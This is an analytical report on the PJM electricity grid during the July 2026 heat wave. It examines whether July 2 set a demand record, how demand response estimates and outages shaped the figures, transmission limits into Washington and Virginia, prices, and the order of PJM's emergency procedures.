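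PJM's wording changed from "likely" to "all-time peak" to "not confirmed" within a week. PJM did not receive complete measurements of customers' reductions that week because the first deadline for meter data was August 31.

### Why news reports disagreed

Storrow (2026), in *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*, reported on July 7 that demand had reached 162 GW, the second-highest PJM had ever recorded. Micek reported on July 10 that PJM had broken a 20-year record. FactSet wrote on July 13 that demand "ultimately fell short of setting a new peak".

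Storrow and FactSet reported metered load, while Micek reported the unrestricted estimate. The full articles disagree less than their opening lines do, because Storrow and FactSet both added that July 2 would probably have set a record without demand response, and Micek quoted Lockwood's warning that PJM had not confirmed a record.

July 2, 2026 ranks third by metered load, so "second-highest" does not match PJM's own ranking. PJM lists 163,853 MW for July 21, 2011, 1,140 MW above even the instantaneous peak of July 2.

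The 2011 peak is easy to miss for two reasons. PJM originally announced it as 158,450 MW, for a smaller territory, and anyone who compares that figure with the restated 2006 record will rank July 2 second. Storrow also used federal data for the Midwest that go back only to 2016. In a series that short, July 2 would be PJM's highest day, and only the well-known 2006 record would seem to exceed it.

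### Like-for-like comparisons

PJM compares an unrestricted estimate for 2026 with a 2006 figure that appears to be metered. This makes the new peak look larger relative to the old one than it was. The first three rows of the table compare figures of the same type, and the last row shows PJM's comparison.

| Measure | August 2, 2006 (MW) | July 2, 2026 (MW) | Difference (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
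| Hourly metered load, PJM's territory at the time | 144,644 | about 162,045 | +17,401 |
| Hourly metered load, today's territory | 165,563 | about 162,045 | −3,518 |
| Unrestricted hourly load, today's territory | 166,929 | 168,158 (preliminary) | +1,229 |
| Metered load in 2006, unrestricted load in 2026 | 165,563 | 168,158 (preliminary) | +2,595 |

The 162,045 MW figure is 168,158 minus 6,113. PJM's published figures for the day do not include the hourly average of metered load, but Energy GPS's figure of roughly 162.2 GW is within about 150 MW of 162,045 MW. The close match suggests that PJM added the full 6,113 MW to its metered load, with no discount for customers who might not deliver. Adding 6,113 MW to 162.2 GW gives 168.3 GW, the figure for July 2 on another of Dajewski's slides, so the two unrestricted figures may differ only because PJM used slightly different meter data.

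In the first row, demand on July 2 is well above the 2006 peak, mainly because PJM's territory has grown. The second row shows that the wires and power plants in today's territory did not carry more power on July 2 than in 2006. The third row is the fairest comparison of how much power customers would have drawn if PJM had paid none of them to stop. The margin there is 0.7%, less than half the margin in PJM's comparison.

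The third row also matters more now that PJM uses demand response much more often. PJM activated it on 15 days between the start of 2025 and mid-October 2026, compared with eight days from 2015 through 2024, according to *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026). Metered peaks from recent summers therefore understate how much electricity customers wanted to use on the hottest days, and ranking those peaks makes growth since the 2010s look slower than it was.

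In ordinary summer weather, peak demand has only recently returned to about its 2006 level. PJM's *Summer 2025 Weather Normalized RTO Coincident Peaks (MW)* (2025) gives a weather-normalized peak of 153,870 MW for 2025. The equivalent figure for 2006 was 154,054 MW. Demand on July 2, 2026 came close to the record, or passed it, because extreme weather arrived when underlying demand was about as high as in 2006.

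### How much of the 6,113 MW must be real

Metered load was 162,045 MW. Demand before reductions exceeded the 2006 record of 165,563 MW if customers cut their use by more than 3,518 MW, which is 58% of the estimated reduction. It exceeded the unrestricted 2006 figure of 166,929 MW if they cut more than 4,884 MW, or 80% of the estimate.

| Share of the 6,113 MW delivered | Reductions (MW) | Unrestricted load (MW) | Compared with 165,563 MW | Compared with 166,929 MW |
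| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6,113 | 168,158 | +2,595 | +1,229 |
| 90% | 5,502 | 167,547 | +1,984 | +618 |
| 67% | 4,096 | 166,141 | +578 | −788 |
| 50% | 3,057 | 165,102 | −461 | −1,827 |

Energy GPS's slightly higher metered figure would lower the two thresholds to about 55% and 77%.

### What the 6,113 MW measures

PJM's providers report how much they expect their customers to be able to cut. The 6,113 MW is the total of those reports for July 2, averaged over the 12 hours from 10 am to 10 pm. Baker gives such a total for every day of the heat wave, including 5,839 MW for July 1, when PJM did not call on load management. The number therefore measures what providers thought they could deliver, although PJM called it estimated "performance" in its July 10 statement, which sounds more like a result.

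A 12-hour average may also be wrong for the hour from 5 to 6 pm. Switching off air conditioners saves the most power in the late afternoon, but an office or workshop that closes at 5 pm has little left to switch off after that. Without hourly figures, it is hard to say which effect was larger.

Some of the reductions were not yet due in that hour. PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026) shows that customers on 30 minutes' notice in the western zones had until 5:15 pm, and that emergency demand response had deadlines of 5:30, 6 and 7 pm. (At 5:36 pm PJM told all load management customers in the BGE, Dominion and Pepco zones to cut their use immediately.)

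The effect of these late deadlines is probably modest. The western zones accounted for about half of PJM's load at the 2025 peak, and customers on 30 minutes' notice made up 54% of committed load management in 2024/25. If both shares applied on July 2, about 1,600 MW of reductions was not due until 15 minutes into the peak hour, which lowers the average reduction over the hour by about 400 MW. Emergency demand response made up 3% of the total, or about 180 MW. Subtracting both amounts lowers the unrestricted estimate to about 167,600 MW, still above both 2006 figures. The true effect was probably smaller, since some customers will have started cutting their use before their deadline.

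Late deadlines alone therefore can't undo the record. The more serious doubt is whether customers delivered what their providers expected.

### How PJM measures reductions afterwards

After an event, providers send PJM their customers' meter data, and PJM calculates the reductions from either the customer baseline or the peak load contribution. Monitoring Analytics (2025), PJM's independent market monitor, judges performance against the baseline. A customer's expected reduction is its baseline minus its "firm service level", the fixed level it has promised to reduce its load to.

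Suppose the factory on the imaginary grid, which cut its load from 8 MW to 4 MW, had promised to cut it to 3 MW. It delivered 4 MW of the expected 5 MW reduction by the baseline method, or 80%. PJM (2025) checks capacity commitments against the peak load contribution, which is 10 MW for this factory, so it delivered 6 MW of an expected 7 MW by the capacity method, or 86%.

The two methods can differ by much more. If the factory had already closed for the week and was drawing only 2 MW, its baseline would also be about 2 MW, so the reduction would be zero under the baseline method but 8 MW under the capacity method. On a day as hot as July 2, the capacity method can also understate a reduction. Peak load contributions for 2026/27 are based on the five highest peaks of 2025, which averaged about 156,300 MW. A shopping center whose air conditioning ran harder on July 2 than on those days would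 have cut more than the capacity method shows.

Since PJM may use either method for unrestricted load, the final figure for July 2 will depend partly on its choice.

### What happened to the estimates in 2025

Demand response performance in PJM was only 67% in the summer of 2025, after earlier results above 90%, and PJM could not explain the drop, according to S&P Global's *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels* (2025). The estimate for July 2, 2026 relies on the same kind of provider report that PJM (2025) found too high the summer before.

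Providers also had the same financial incentives in 2026. PJM can fine providers for falling short during declared shortages, but Baker's slides mark July 2 and July 3 as events outside those shortages. PJM lets a provider use its results from such days in place of its yearly test.

However, multiplying 6,113 MW by 67% may understate the reduction. The 67% is a share of what providers had committed, and they seem to have expected to deliver less than that on July 2. They had 8,821 MW of load management registered in February 2026. If the total was similar in July, the 6,113 MW they expected was only about 69% of it.

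Providers also expected smaller reductions than in the previous summer, although the weather was hotter. PJM (2025) lists expected reductions of 7,161 MW for June 23, 2025 and 7,086 MW for the next day. Providers may have become more cautious after their poor results, in which case the 2026 figure is more reliable than the 2025 ones. Alternatively, they may have had fewer customers.

The peaks of June 23 and 24, 2025 allow a more direct test because PJM has published final values for them. In July 2025, PJM put the two peaks at 161,770 and 162,401 MW. The final values are 160,649 and 160,629 MW, about 1,100 and 1,800 MW lower. A similar drop would put the July 2, 2026 peak between about 166,400 and 167,000 MW, still above the 2006 record of 165,563 MW.

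A proportional comparison suggests that the 2006 record may still stand. Metered load on the two June days peaked at 160,158 and 158,097 MW, so the early estimates imply about 5,900 MW of reductions over the two days together, and the final figures imply about 3,000 MW, or 51% as much. If only 51% of the 6,113 MW reduction estimated for July 2 was real, unrestricted load that day was about 165,200 MW, below the record of 165,563 MW.

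This calculation is rough because PJM may have based the early estimates on instantaneous readings, which are higher than hourly averages. On July 2, 2026, the gap between the two was about 670 MW. If the gap was the same on each of the June days, about two-thirds of the early reductions remained in the final figures, enough to break the record. PJM also revised the final list to account for some generators on customers' premises, which is unrelated to how well demand response performed. The range from about half to two-thirds includes the 58% needed to break the record, so the 2025 peaks don't settle the question.

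### A check that does not use providers' reports

Another way to estimate demand on July 2 is to compare it with July 1, when PJM did not use load management. Metered load peaked at 161.6 GW that day, and the load-weighted high was 95°F. July 2 was 2°F hotter. To pass 165,563 MW, demand before reductions had to be about 4 GW higher than on July 1, or about 2 GW for each extra degree.

Between June 29 and July 1, the peak rose by about 2.5 GW per degree. Part of that rise came from heat building up in walls and roofs, which would have continued on July 2. If the same rate held that day, demand before reductions would have been about 166.6 GW, and customers would have delivered about 75% of the reductions their providers expected. That demand would be above the 2006 record of 165,563 MW but about 300 MW below 166,929 MW.

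This estimate relies on a difference of only two degrees, and because PJM rounds the temperatures, the true increase could have been anything from just over one degree to almost three. If most air conditioners were already running at full power on July 1, load would have risen more slowly than before. Some offices may also have emptied early before the long weekend. Still, the estimate does not depend on what providers told PJM, and it is in the same range as most of the estimates based on 2025. On this evidence, demand before reductions probably exceeded 165,563 MW and probably did not exceed 166,929 MW, but neither conclusion is secure.

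### No final figure by December 2026

Providers had until August 31 to submit the meter data for July 2 energy payments, which matches the 60 days Lockwood mentioned. The data for checking capacity commitments were due on September 14.

On October 15, a month after the second deadline, PJM's head of system operations, Souder, still wrote of "a new preliminary record" of approximately 168,000 MW. In *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, a review for ReliabilityFirst, Hanson also calls the data preliminary and repeats the figure of 168,158 MW.

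Souder's figure is only weak evidence that the meter data supported the estimate, because PJM has kept using early figures after publishing better ones. A year-end review by PJM (2026), reposted on January 1, 2026, still put the June 23, 2025 peak at about 162,400 MW, even though PJM's final list, dated seven weeks earlier, put it at 160,649 MW.

The 2026 results are also later than the 2025 results were. PJM presented its 2025 demand response results on November 3, 2025, and its final list of peaks is dated November 14. As of December 5, 2026, PJM does not appear to have published either for summer 2026. A search also found no third-quarter report from Monitoring Analytics that would settle the question. The materials on PJM's Load Analysis Subcommittee page, which run through the November 24 meeting, do not list a final summer peak. The subcommittee next meets on January 26, 2027.

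Through the end of July, July 2 had the highest demand of the summer. In the second heat wave, hourly load reached a preliminary 159,021 MW on July 15, according to Hanson.

The 2027 load forecast is a likely place for a final figure. PJM released the last two forecasts in January. The historical peaks in these reports are unrestricted, so July 2 would have to beat 166,929 MW to rank first there. If the final figure falls between 165,563 and 166,929 MW, PJM's operations staff could call July 2 a record while its planners still ranked 2006 first.

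## Why was supply tight on the evenings of July 2 and 3?

PJM used every available generator on July 2, according to remarks by Dajewski that Micek reported. Supply was still tight because about 5,600 MW more capacity than usual was out of service, solar output fell faster than demand after 6 pm, and power lines could not carry enough electricity into Baltimore, Washington and Virginia. The heat also left PJM's neighbors with little power to spare. The main cause was probably outages on July 2 and transmission limits on July 3.

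### Outages

At the July 2 peak, 18,363 MW of generating capacity was unexpectedly unavailable. PJM's average for the top ten summer peak days of the last three years was 12,800 MW. The difference of 5,563 MW was nearly as large as the 6,113 MW that demand response providers expected to deliver, so PJM could have managed with far less demand response if outages had been at their average level.

Dajewski gives these preliminary figures:

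| Time | Forced outages (MW) |
| --- | --- |
| July 1 peak | 14,856 |
| July 2 peak | 18,363 |
| July 3 peak | 18,071 |
| Highest figure of the heat wave | 19,395 |

The highest outage figure was 10.6% of PJM's capacity. Outages were also high during the mid-July heat wave, for which PJM (2026) lists 17,707 MW, or 9.7%.

Outages grew by about 3,500 MW between the July 1 and July 2 peaks. Some units tripped shortly before noon on July 2, and Smoker and Kimmel say this caused a brief reserve shortage around 11:45 am. More units tripped at about 5 pm, as load neared its peak. PJM has not said which plants tripped or how much they had been producing.

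PJM also has not published megawatt figures by fuel or cause. Dajewski's charts break down the outages by fuel (natural gas, coal, renewables and other fuels) and by cause (plant equipment, ambient air, environmental or emissions limits, and "other/unknown"). The ambient air category covers plants that lose output in the heat without breaking down. Hot air is thinner, for example, so a gas turbine takes in less of it and produces less power. Federal waivers let units totaling about 3,250 MW exceed their emissions limits, which would otherwise have kept more capacity idle.

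Some of the outages may have begun as planned maintenance. On June 25, PJM recalled plants from maintenance and gave their owners until the start of June 29 to finish. After that, it counted unfinished maintenance as a forced outage. But this can't explain the jump between July 1 and July 2, because the deadline had already passed.

### From the load peak to sunset

Net load was 148,990 MW when metered load peaked at 5:55 pm on July 2. Wind and solar plants were therefore supplying about 13,700 MW, assuming PJM used the same load reading for both figures.

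Net load then rose by 4,508 MW, to 153,498 MW, while load fell. If load fell by 3,000 MW, for instance, wind and solar output must have fallen by about 7,500 MW.

The times below are Eastern and come mainly from Dajewski, Baker and PJM's (2026) log of July operations. AP South is a group of power lines, described in the next part.

| Time on July 2 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 5 pm | Some generators trip |
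| 5:55 pm | Metered load peaks; net load is 148,990 MW |
| 6 pm | PJM's log shows the first trading restrictions to protect AP South |
| Later in the evening | Net load peaks at 153,498 MW |
| About 8:35 pm | The sun sets in Philadelphia and Washington |
| 9 pm | PJM releases emergency demand response |
| 9:30 pm | PJM releases the remaining demand response; the sun sets in Chicago |
| 11:15 pm | The AP South restrictions end |

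Dajewski charts net load through the day but does not state when it peaked. Shortages on two earlier evenings suggest that the hardest stretch began around 8 pm. On June 29, PJM ran short of reserves from about 8 to 8:20 pm because solar output was dropping faster than steam plants could increase theirs, according to Smith and Kimmel. PJM ran short again on July 1, from about 8 to 9:05 pm. Smoker and Kimmel attribute that shortage to many overloaded lines and to solar output falling sooner than PJM expected.

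PJM had not called on load management on either of those evenings. On July 2 it kept all of its load management running past 8:30 pm, and Smoker and Kimmel list no reserve shortage that evening, even though the day was hotter and more plants were out. Customers' reductions are a likely reason there was no shortage. Without them, other sources would have had to supply about 159,600 MW at the net load peak if customers were delivering all 6,113 MW of reductions, or about 157,600 MW if they were delivering two-thirds of that.

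### Why power could not reach Baltimore, Washington and Virginia

Power plants in Ohio can do little to supply Washington when the transmission lines between them are full. The main bottleneck on both evenings was AP South, a group of 500-kilovolt lines that bring power from West Virginia and western Maryland toward Washington and Virginia. PJM monitors the combined flow on these lines and calls such a group an interface.

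Most lines have a thermal limit because too much current heats the metal until it sags or is damaged. AP South usually reaches its voltage limit first.

Lines, transformers and motors that run on alternating current need magnetic fields, which build up and collapse 120 times a second. Reactive power sustains these fields. It does no useful work, but voltage falls when there is too little of it. A heavily loaded line consumes reactive power roughly in proportion to the square of the current, so a 10% increase in current raises that consumption by about 21%. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so power plants and special equipment near the receiving end have to provide most of it.

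As more power crosses the interface, voltage at the far end drops, slowly at first and then steeply. Air conditioner motors make this worse because they tend to draw more current as the voltage falls. Past a certain flow, the voltage can collapse and black out a region even if no line has overheated.

PJM therefore calculates how much power can cross safely even if an important line or plant suddenly fails, and tries to keep the flow below that limit. Raising voltages in advance increases the limit, as PJM explained in a May notice that PA Environment Daily (2026) reprinted. A plant in Virginia helps because its output doesn't have to cross the interface and because it can supply reactive power where voltage is weakest.

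Dajewski reports that voltage limits of this kind restricted flows into the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones. The evening drop in solar output probably added to the problem, because Virginia has many solar plants and needed more power from elsewhere as their output fell.

The limits mattered most on July 3. Metered load was probably 6,000 to 8,000 MW lower than on July 2, and outages were about the same, yet PJM again had to use emergency procedures. Chicago was cooler but the East was still hot, so a larger share of demand was in the East. This increased flows into the region, according to *By The Thermostat's Red Glare*, an analysis by the energy data company Grid Status. PJM's log shows restrictions on AP South from 12:57 pm on July 3 until 10:30 pm on July 4.

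Smaller lines and transformers were also at their limits. PJM issues a "post-contingency local load relief warning" when the failure of one piece of equipment would overload another. The log has 28 of these warnings for July 2, and 14 were for the Dominion zone, including nine between 4:14 and 5:27 pm. For all 14, PJM noted that it had no generation or switching available to fix the overload, so its only option if the failure happened would be to cut off local customers.

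These problems can occur without record heat. During a heat wave on May 18–20, when the load-weighted temperature reached only 89°F, PJM called on about 710 MW of demand response in the same three zones because of a transmission constraint (PJM, 2026). An outage on the Otter Creek–Conastone line between Pennsylvania and Maryland may also have made July worse than usual. Enverus (2026), an energy data company, expected the line to return in August and ease flows from the north.

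### Trade with neighbors

PJM often exports power in hot weather. In the mid-July heat wave it consistently sent 6,000 MW to MISO, the grid operator to its west, according to Hanson. In early July it cut those exports to keep more power in its own region.

Dajewski gives the cuts for the heat wave in megawatt-hours (MWh):

| Trades cut | Amount (MWh) |
| --- | --- |
| Non-firm exports | about 22,500 |
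| Firm exports | about 4,000 |
| Imports cut by PJM to relieve its lines | about 12,200 |
| Imports cut by neighbors for other reasons | about 1,200 |

Firm trades have reserved space on the transmission lines, so operators cut the non-firm ones first. The export cuts add up to 26,500 MWh. Spread over ten difficult hours, that is 2,650 MW, about the output of two or three large nuclear reactors.

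PJM turned away 12,200 MWh of imports while it was short of power because of where the shortage was. Power from the west or south can add to the flow across AP South on its way to customers, and flow beyond the voltage limit would have put the region at risk. PJM used NERC's "transmission loading relief" procedure, which cuts scheduled trades according to how much they load the line in question. At level 5A, the highest PJM used, the procedure can also cut firm trades.

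According to Hanson, PJM became a net importer for a time on July 3 and again on July 4 because of the export cuts. Hanson does not give the hours.

Neighboring grids could not have offered PJM much more power. MISO's load had reached 121 GW on June 30, its highest in at least ten years, and New York's peaked at about 31 GW on July 2, as Storrow reported. Grid Status found that, with the demand met by rooftop solar added back, New York and New England each came within about 500 MW of their all-time records that day. At 6:32 pm on July 3, New York called for shared reserves after the "loss of multiple imports and generators". PJM logged the event under New York's region, so the losses were probably there.

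### Which fuels met the peak

Natural gas plants supplied more than 70 GW at the July 2 evening peak, over 40% of load, according to FactSet. Wind and solar supplied about 13.7 GW, based on the net load figures.

Nuclear output barely changes from hour to hour. *First U.S. Summer 2026 Heat Wave and Power Generation* (2026), from the Washington energy research foundation EPRINC, reports an hourly average of 111.5 GW for nuclear, coal and gas together. A companion summary, *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026), gives 24.2 GW for coal and 55.0 GW for gas, which leaves about 32 GW for nuclear. If nuclear plants produced that much at the peak, coal, hydropower, oil, smaller sources and any net imports covered the remaining 45 GW or so.

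### Prices

PJM calculates a separate price for each location. When transmission lines have spare capacity, prices are similar everywhere. Once a line reaches its limit, any additional power needed on the far side has to come from a plant there, even if that plant is much more expensive. The price then rises on that side only, and the difference between the two sides is the cost of congestion.

Traders use the Western Hub price, an average over many locations, as a benchmark. The day-ahead price for July 2 averaged $479.27 per MWh over the on-peak hours (7 am to 11 pm on weekdays). Micek calls this the highest on record for any summer day. The all-time high, $890.01, came during a winter storm in January 2026.

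Real-time prices went higher still. Modo Energy's *PJM in July 2026* (2026), an analysis for battery owners, compares the day-ahead price for the July 2 peak, $1,220, with a real-time price of $1,869. FactSet's figures show how much more expensive the Dominion zone was:

| Real-time price ($ per MWh) | All of PJM | Dominion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest hour, July 1–3 | 1,870 | above 2,120 |
| Average, July 1–3 | 348 | 467 |
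| Average for 2026 to date | 64 | 98 |

The highest PJM-wide price was only about $20 above $1,849, the most that demand response customers on 30 minutes' notice could ask for cutting their use. Demand response can set the market price in PJM and may have done so in that hour, but PJM has not said whether it did.

Some local prices were far above the zone averages. Grid Status found that congestion at a substation serving a data center in northern Virginia often added more than $500 to the Dominion price in the daytime and regularly more than $1,000 in the evening. Prices at one location in rural southwestern Delaware often exceeded $4,000. On both days, PJM also issued an overload warning for one of the lines behind that price, between Concord and Laurel. The warning was for a flow of just 76 megavolt-amperes, roughly 76 MW.

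The few expensive days raised the average price for the month. PJM's *Markets Report* (2026) gives a load-weighted average of $102 per MWh for July, up from $59 a year earlier.

### The market monitor's criticism

As of December 5, 2026, PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, does not appear to have published an account of July 2 and 3. Its *Market Monitor Report* of August 19, 2026 criticizes how PJM prices overloaded lines, which may be relevant to those evenings.

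When no plant can relieve a full line, PJM's operators may let the flow exceed the limit. The pricing software then applies a penalty, normally $2,000 per MWh, that feeds into prices at the affected locations. PJM also lowers line limits in the software, typically by 5%, to trigger the penalty earlier. Monitoring Analytics says penalties triggered this way are wrong about 94% of the time.

These penalties accounted for 45% of the increase in PJM's average real-time price between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Most of the violations on 500-kilovolt lines occurred during a January winter storm, but 230-kilovolt lines in northern Virginia's data center area exceeded their limits for several hours on May 26. Grid Status lists lines and transformers in the same area among the main constraints during the July heat wave. Monitoring Analytics has not said whether PJM lowered the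 limits on that equipment too. If PJM did, part of the price there would be a result of its settings.

### What advocates make of the fuel mix

EPRINC argues that dispatchable plants, whose output operators can raise when needed, kept PJM supplied during the heat wave. From one week to the next, average coal output rose from 14.3 to 24.2 GW and gas output from 43.6 to 55.0 GW, while wind and solar stayed at 7.5 GW. The Coal Hub's *Coal and natural gas carried PJM electricity generation during U.S. heat wave* (2026) concludes that growing demand will make such plants more important.

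The figures are good evidence that PJM depended on coal and gas, but weaker evidence about what it should build, because coal and gas plants were almost the only ones with output in reserve. Wind, solar and nuclear plants normally produce all they can. The averages also include the nights. At the load peak on July 2, wind and solar were producing nearly twice EPRINC's average. American Clean Power, a trade association, reports that wind and solar output across the affected regions rose in the highest-demand hours, according to REGlobal's *Clean power delivers during heatwaves in US* (2026). Both claims can be true, since EPRINC's averages cover whole weeks and American Clean Power's claim covers only the busiest hours.

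*PJM lags badly in renewable, battery buildout, consumers pay the price* (Wamsted, 2026) compares PJM with Texas. Real-time prices in PJM neared $2,000 in the peak hour of July 2 and stayed above $200 until 9:30 pm. The Texas grid set a demand record of 91,089 MW on July 22 at an average price of $29.11. Solar plants met 31.5% of that peak, and batteries later supplied more than 10,000 MW for over an hour as the sun went down. Evergreen Action (2026), a climate advocacy group, promotes an August news article by Storrow that makes the same comparison.

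PJM has very few batteries. Grid Status found that they discharged less than those in MISO or New England, which are both smaller grids. Batteries would have been more useful on July 2 than solar panels alone because net load peaked after load did.

But the comparison with Texas leaves out differences in outages and transmission. New solar plants in Ohio would have done little for Washington because AP South was at its limit, but batteries in northern Virginia could have helped a good deal. Wamsted's comparison of Texas in 2026 with Texas in 2023 is more convincing. The price in the record hour of 2023 was $4,477.12, with a lower load and about a third as much solar output, but other things may also have changed in those three years. PJM could improve the evidence on both sides by publishing its outages by fuel, which would show how much of the missing 18,363 MW was coal and gas.

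## Which emergency procedures did PJM activate, and in what order?

Between 4:45 and 5:36 pm on July 2, PJM took six emergency steps. The last was an order for every power plant and every load management customer in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones to act immediately. PJM did not use the main measures left under its rules after that, which were to move data centers to backup generators, lower the voltage and cut off customers. On July 3, it called on demand response earlier in the day than on July 2 and did not repeat the order for immediate action.

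### Alerts, warnings and actions

*Manual 13*, PJM's rulebook for emergencies, sorts procedures by how soon people have to act (PJM, 2026). PJM issues an alert a day or more ahead so that plant and power line operators can prepare. It issues a warning in real time, usually before an action, which is an instruction to do something now. In June 2026 PJM added a "capacity advisory", which it would normally issue three to five days ahead when supply looks tight, but its log of the heat wave lists none.

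The manual has two parallel sets of steps. PJM uses the capacity steps when it has too little generation, and the "transmission security" steps when power lines can't carry enough electricity into one area. Many of the names are the same, but only the capacity steps come with NERC's energy emergency levels. This table lists the capacity steps in their usual order, which dispatchers may change:

| Step | Who has to do what | Level | Used on July 2 or 3? |
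| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Pre-emergency demand response | Most load management customers cut their use | – | Both days |
| 2. Emergency demand response | Customers whose generators may run only in an emergency start them | EEA2 | Both days |
| 3. Primary reserve warning | Plant operators prepare to turn reserves into output | – | No |
| 4. Maximum generation action | Plants go to their emergency maximum; PJM recalls exports as needed | – | July 2; transmission version on July 3 |
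| 5. Voltage reduction warning | Plants switch off non-critical equipment; utilities prepare to lower voltage | – | No |
| 6. Curtailment of non-essential building load | Utilities turn off lights and equipment in their own offices | – | No |
| 7. Deploy all resources | All plants start and run at full output; load management customers cut their use at once | EEA2 | Transmission version on July 2 |
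| 8. Manual load dump warning | Utilities prepare to cut off customers | EEA3 | No |
| 9. Voltage reduction | Utilities lower the voltage, usually by 5% | EEA2 or EEA3 | No |
| 10. Manual load dump | Utilities cut off customers within five minutes | EEA3 | No |

The warning and action for backup generators come between steps 7 and 8. PJM saves voltage reduction for later because it counts the potential relief as part of its reserves.

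PJM declares EEA1 when it issues a maximum generation alert, normally the day before. At EEA1, it has committed all its available supply and is concerned about keeping its required reserves. EEA3 means it can no longer maintain its minimum reserves.

PJM dispatchers must declare EEA2 before they can call on emergency demand response, so declaring it is partly a formality. On July 3 PJM declared it at 2 pm, hours before the evening peak, to build up reserves. The declaration alone is therefore weak evidence that PJM was running out of power.

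The current version of the manual took effect on June 24, one day before the first alert of the heat wave. It renamed most of the transmission steps and added the procedure for backup generators. On July 13, PJM (2026) was still asking members to update their settings to receive notifications of the new message types. PJM also broadcasts its emergency procedures to members over its All-Call system, so a member with old settings would have had another way to learn of them.

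### Preparations

PJM's log for June shows the first two hot weather alerts at 11:30 am on June 25 and the recall of plants from maintenance half an hour later. This table combines them with the later notices in the July log:

| Notice | Area | When PJM issued it | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot weather alert | Western region | June 25, 11:30 am | June 29 |
| Hot weather alert | All of PJM | June 25, 11:30 am; extended July 2, 1:46 pm | June 30 to July 4 |
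| Hot weather alert | Mid-Atlantic and Southern regions | July 3, 10:02 am | July 5 |
| Maintenance recall | All of PJM | June 25, noon | Until July 6, 7 am |
| Maximum generation and load management alert (EEA1) | All of PJM | June 30, 11:12 am; July 1, 4:18 pm; July 2, 4:10 pm | July 1, 2 and 3 |
| Low voltage alert | All of PJM | June 30, 11:18 am, then one for each day | July 1 to 4 |
| Heavy-load voltage warning | All of PJM | 10 am on July 1, 11 am on July 2, 10:30 am on July 3 | Same day |
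| Transmission security load management alert | BGE, Dominion and Pepco | July 3, 4:46 pm | July 4 |
| Geomagnetic disturbance warning | All of PJM | July 4, 1 am | Until July 5, 8 am |

PJM can issue a hot weather alert when it expects several humid days above 90°F, or above 93°F in the Dominion and East Kentucky zones. Operators of plants and lines then look for maintenance and testing they can postpone. Plant operators also update PJM on how quickly each unit can start, how long it can run and how much fuel it has. PJM's staff allow for extra plant outages in each zone when they check whether the day-ahead market will commit enough generation. The allowances in the manual total 5,100 to 7,900 MW for all of PJM, although PJM cautions that they can't necessarily be added together.

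The American Public Power Association, relaying PJM's statement of July 3, gives July 3 as the deadline for finishing maintenance, but the log gives 12:01 am on June 29. The log is the better source here because it quotes the message PJM sent to plant owners.

PJM issues a maximum generation alert to notify operators that it is counting on "maximum emergency" output, which plants normally hold back for reasons other than cost. Operators suspend high-risk tests, and PJM warns neighboring grids that it may cut its exports. The load management part of the alert warns that PJM may call on demand response, but customers don't have to do anything at this stage. PJM kept the alert in force all day on July 1 but did not call on load management.

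PJM issues low voltage alerts for days when it expects heavy load to pull down voltages on its main lines. Utilities and plant operators then check the equipment that supplies reactive power and report any faults. PJM also considers widening the safety margin on interfaces such as AP South, the group of lines into Washington and Virginia. The margin is normally 50 MW below the voltage limit, and PJM can raise it to 300 MW. A wider margin makes a voltage collapse less likely but lets less power through. PJM hasn't published which margin it used on July 2.

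Under a heavy-load voltage warning, utilities switch on capacitors, which supply reactive power, and disconnect reactors, which absorb it, on their lower-voltage lines. Plant operators make sure their automatic voltage regulators are working.

The geomagnetic warning was for a solar storm rated at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. Solar storms drive extra currents through transformers, which makes them consume more reactive power. That was a risk while AP South was near its voltage limit, but the log shows no further action in response to the storm.

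### July 2

PJM called on demand response in stages. PJM's timetable of July 8 gives the times at which customers had to have reduced their use:

| Customers | Notified July 2 | Reductions due July 2 | Notified July 3 | Reductions due July 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-emergency, 120 minutes' notice | 11:30 am | 1:30 pm | 11 am | 1 pm |
| Pre-emergency, 60 minutes | 12:30 pm | 1:30 pm | 11 am | Noon |
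| Pre-emergency, 30 minutes, eastern zones and AEP | 3:45 pm | 4:15 pm | 1 pm | 1:30 pm |
| Pre-emergency, 30 minutes, other western zones | 4:45 pm | 5:15 pm | 1 pm | 1:30 pm |
| Emergency, 30 minutes | 5 pm | 5:30 pm | 2 pm | 2:30 pm |
| Emergency, 60 minutes | 5 pm | 6 pm | 2 pm | 3 pm |
| Emergency, 120 minutes | 5 pm | 7 pm | 2 pm | 4 pm |

PJM made the 11:30 am call about 15 minutes before a brief reserve shortage, so it was probably acting on its forecast for the evening. It called customers on 60 minutes' notice at 12:30 pm so that they and the customers called at 11:30 am would all be ready at 1:30 pm. PJM could wait to call customers on 30 minutes' notice until it knew more about the evening. It called most of those in the East an hour before those in the West, perhaps because the lines into the East were already close to their limits.

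The timetable and the log differ on when PJM called on AEP, the large zone that American Electric Power serves from Michigan to Virginia. The log includes AEP in the 3:45 pm call, while the timetable and Baker's slides put it in the 4:45 pm call. The table above follows the log, which PJM's dispatchers use to record messages as they send them. Either way, AEP's customers had to reduce their use well before load peaked at 5:55 pm. But the log has no separate entry for the 4:45 pm call or for the 11 am calls on July 3, so those times come from the timetable.

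The other steps followed between 4:49 and 6 pm:

| Start on July 2 | Step | Area | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4:49 pm | Heavy-load voltage action | All of PJM | 8:50 pm |
| 5:00 pm | Emergency demand response and EEA2 | Nearly all zones | 9:00 pm |
| 5:18 pm | Maximum generation action | Mid-Atlantic and Southern regions | 8:40 pm |
| 5:32 pm | Backup-generator warning | Mid-Atlantic and Southern regions | 8:20 pm |
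| 5:36 pm | Deploy all resources (transmission security) | BGE, Pepco and Dominion | 8:30 pm |
| 6:00 pm | Transmission loading relief | AP South | 11:15 pm |

**At 4:49 pm**, PJM issued the voltage action, which instructed plants to act on the morning's preparations. Plants connected at 230 kilovolts or below had to produce more reactive power where it was needed to support voltage. Plants on the highest-voltage lines had to keep some reactive power in reserve to support voltage if a line or another plant failed.

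At **5:00 pm**, PJM called on emergency demand response, at about the time several generators tripped. The call probably added little, because these participants accounted for only about 180 MW. Participants on 120 minutes' notice had until 7 pm to respond, which was too late for the load peak but in time for the net load peak.

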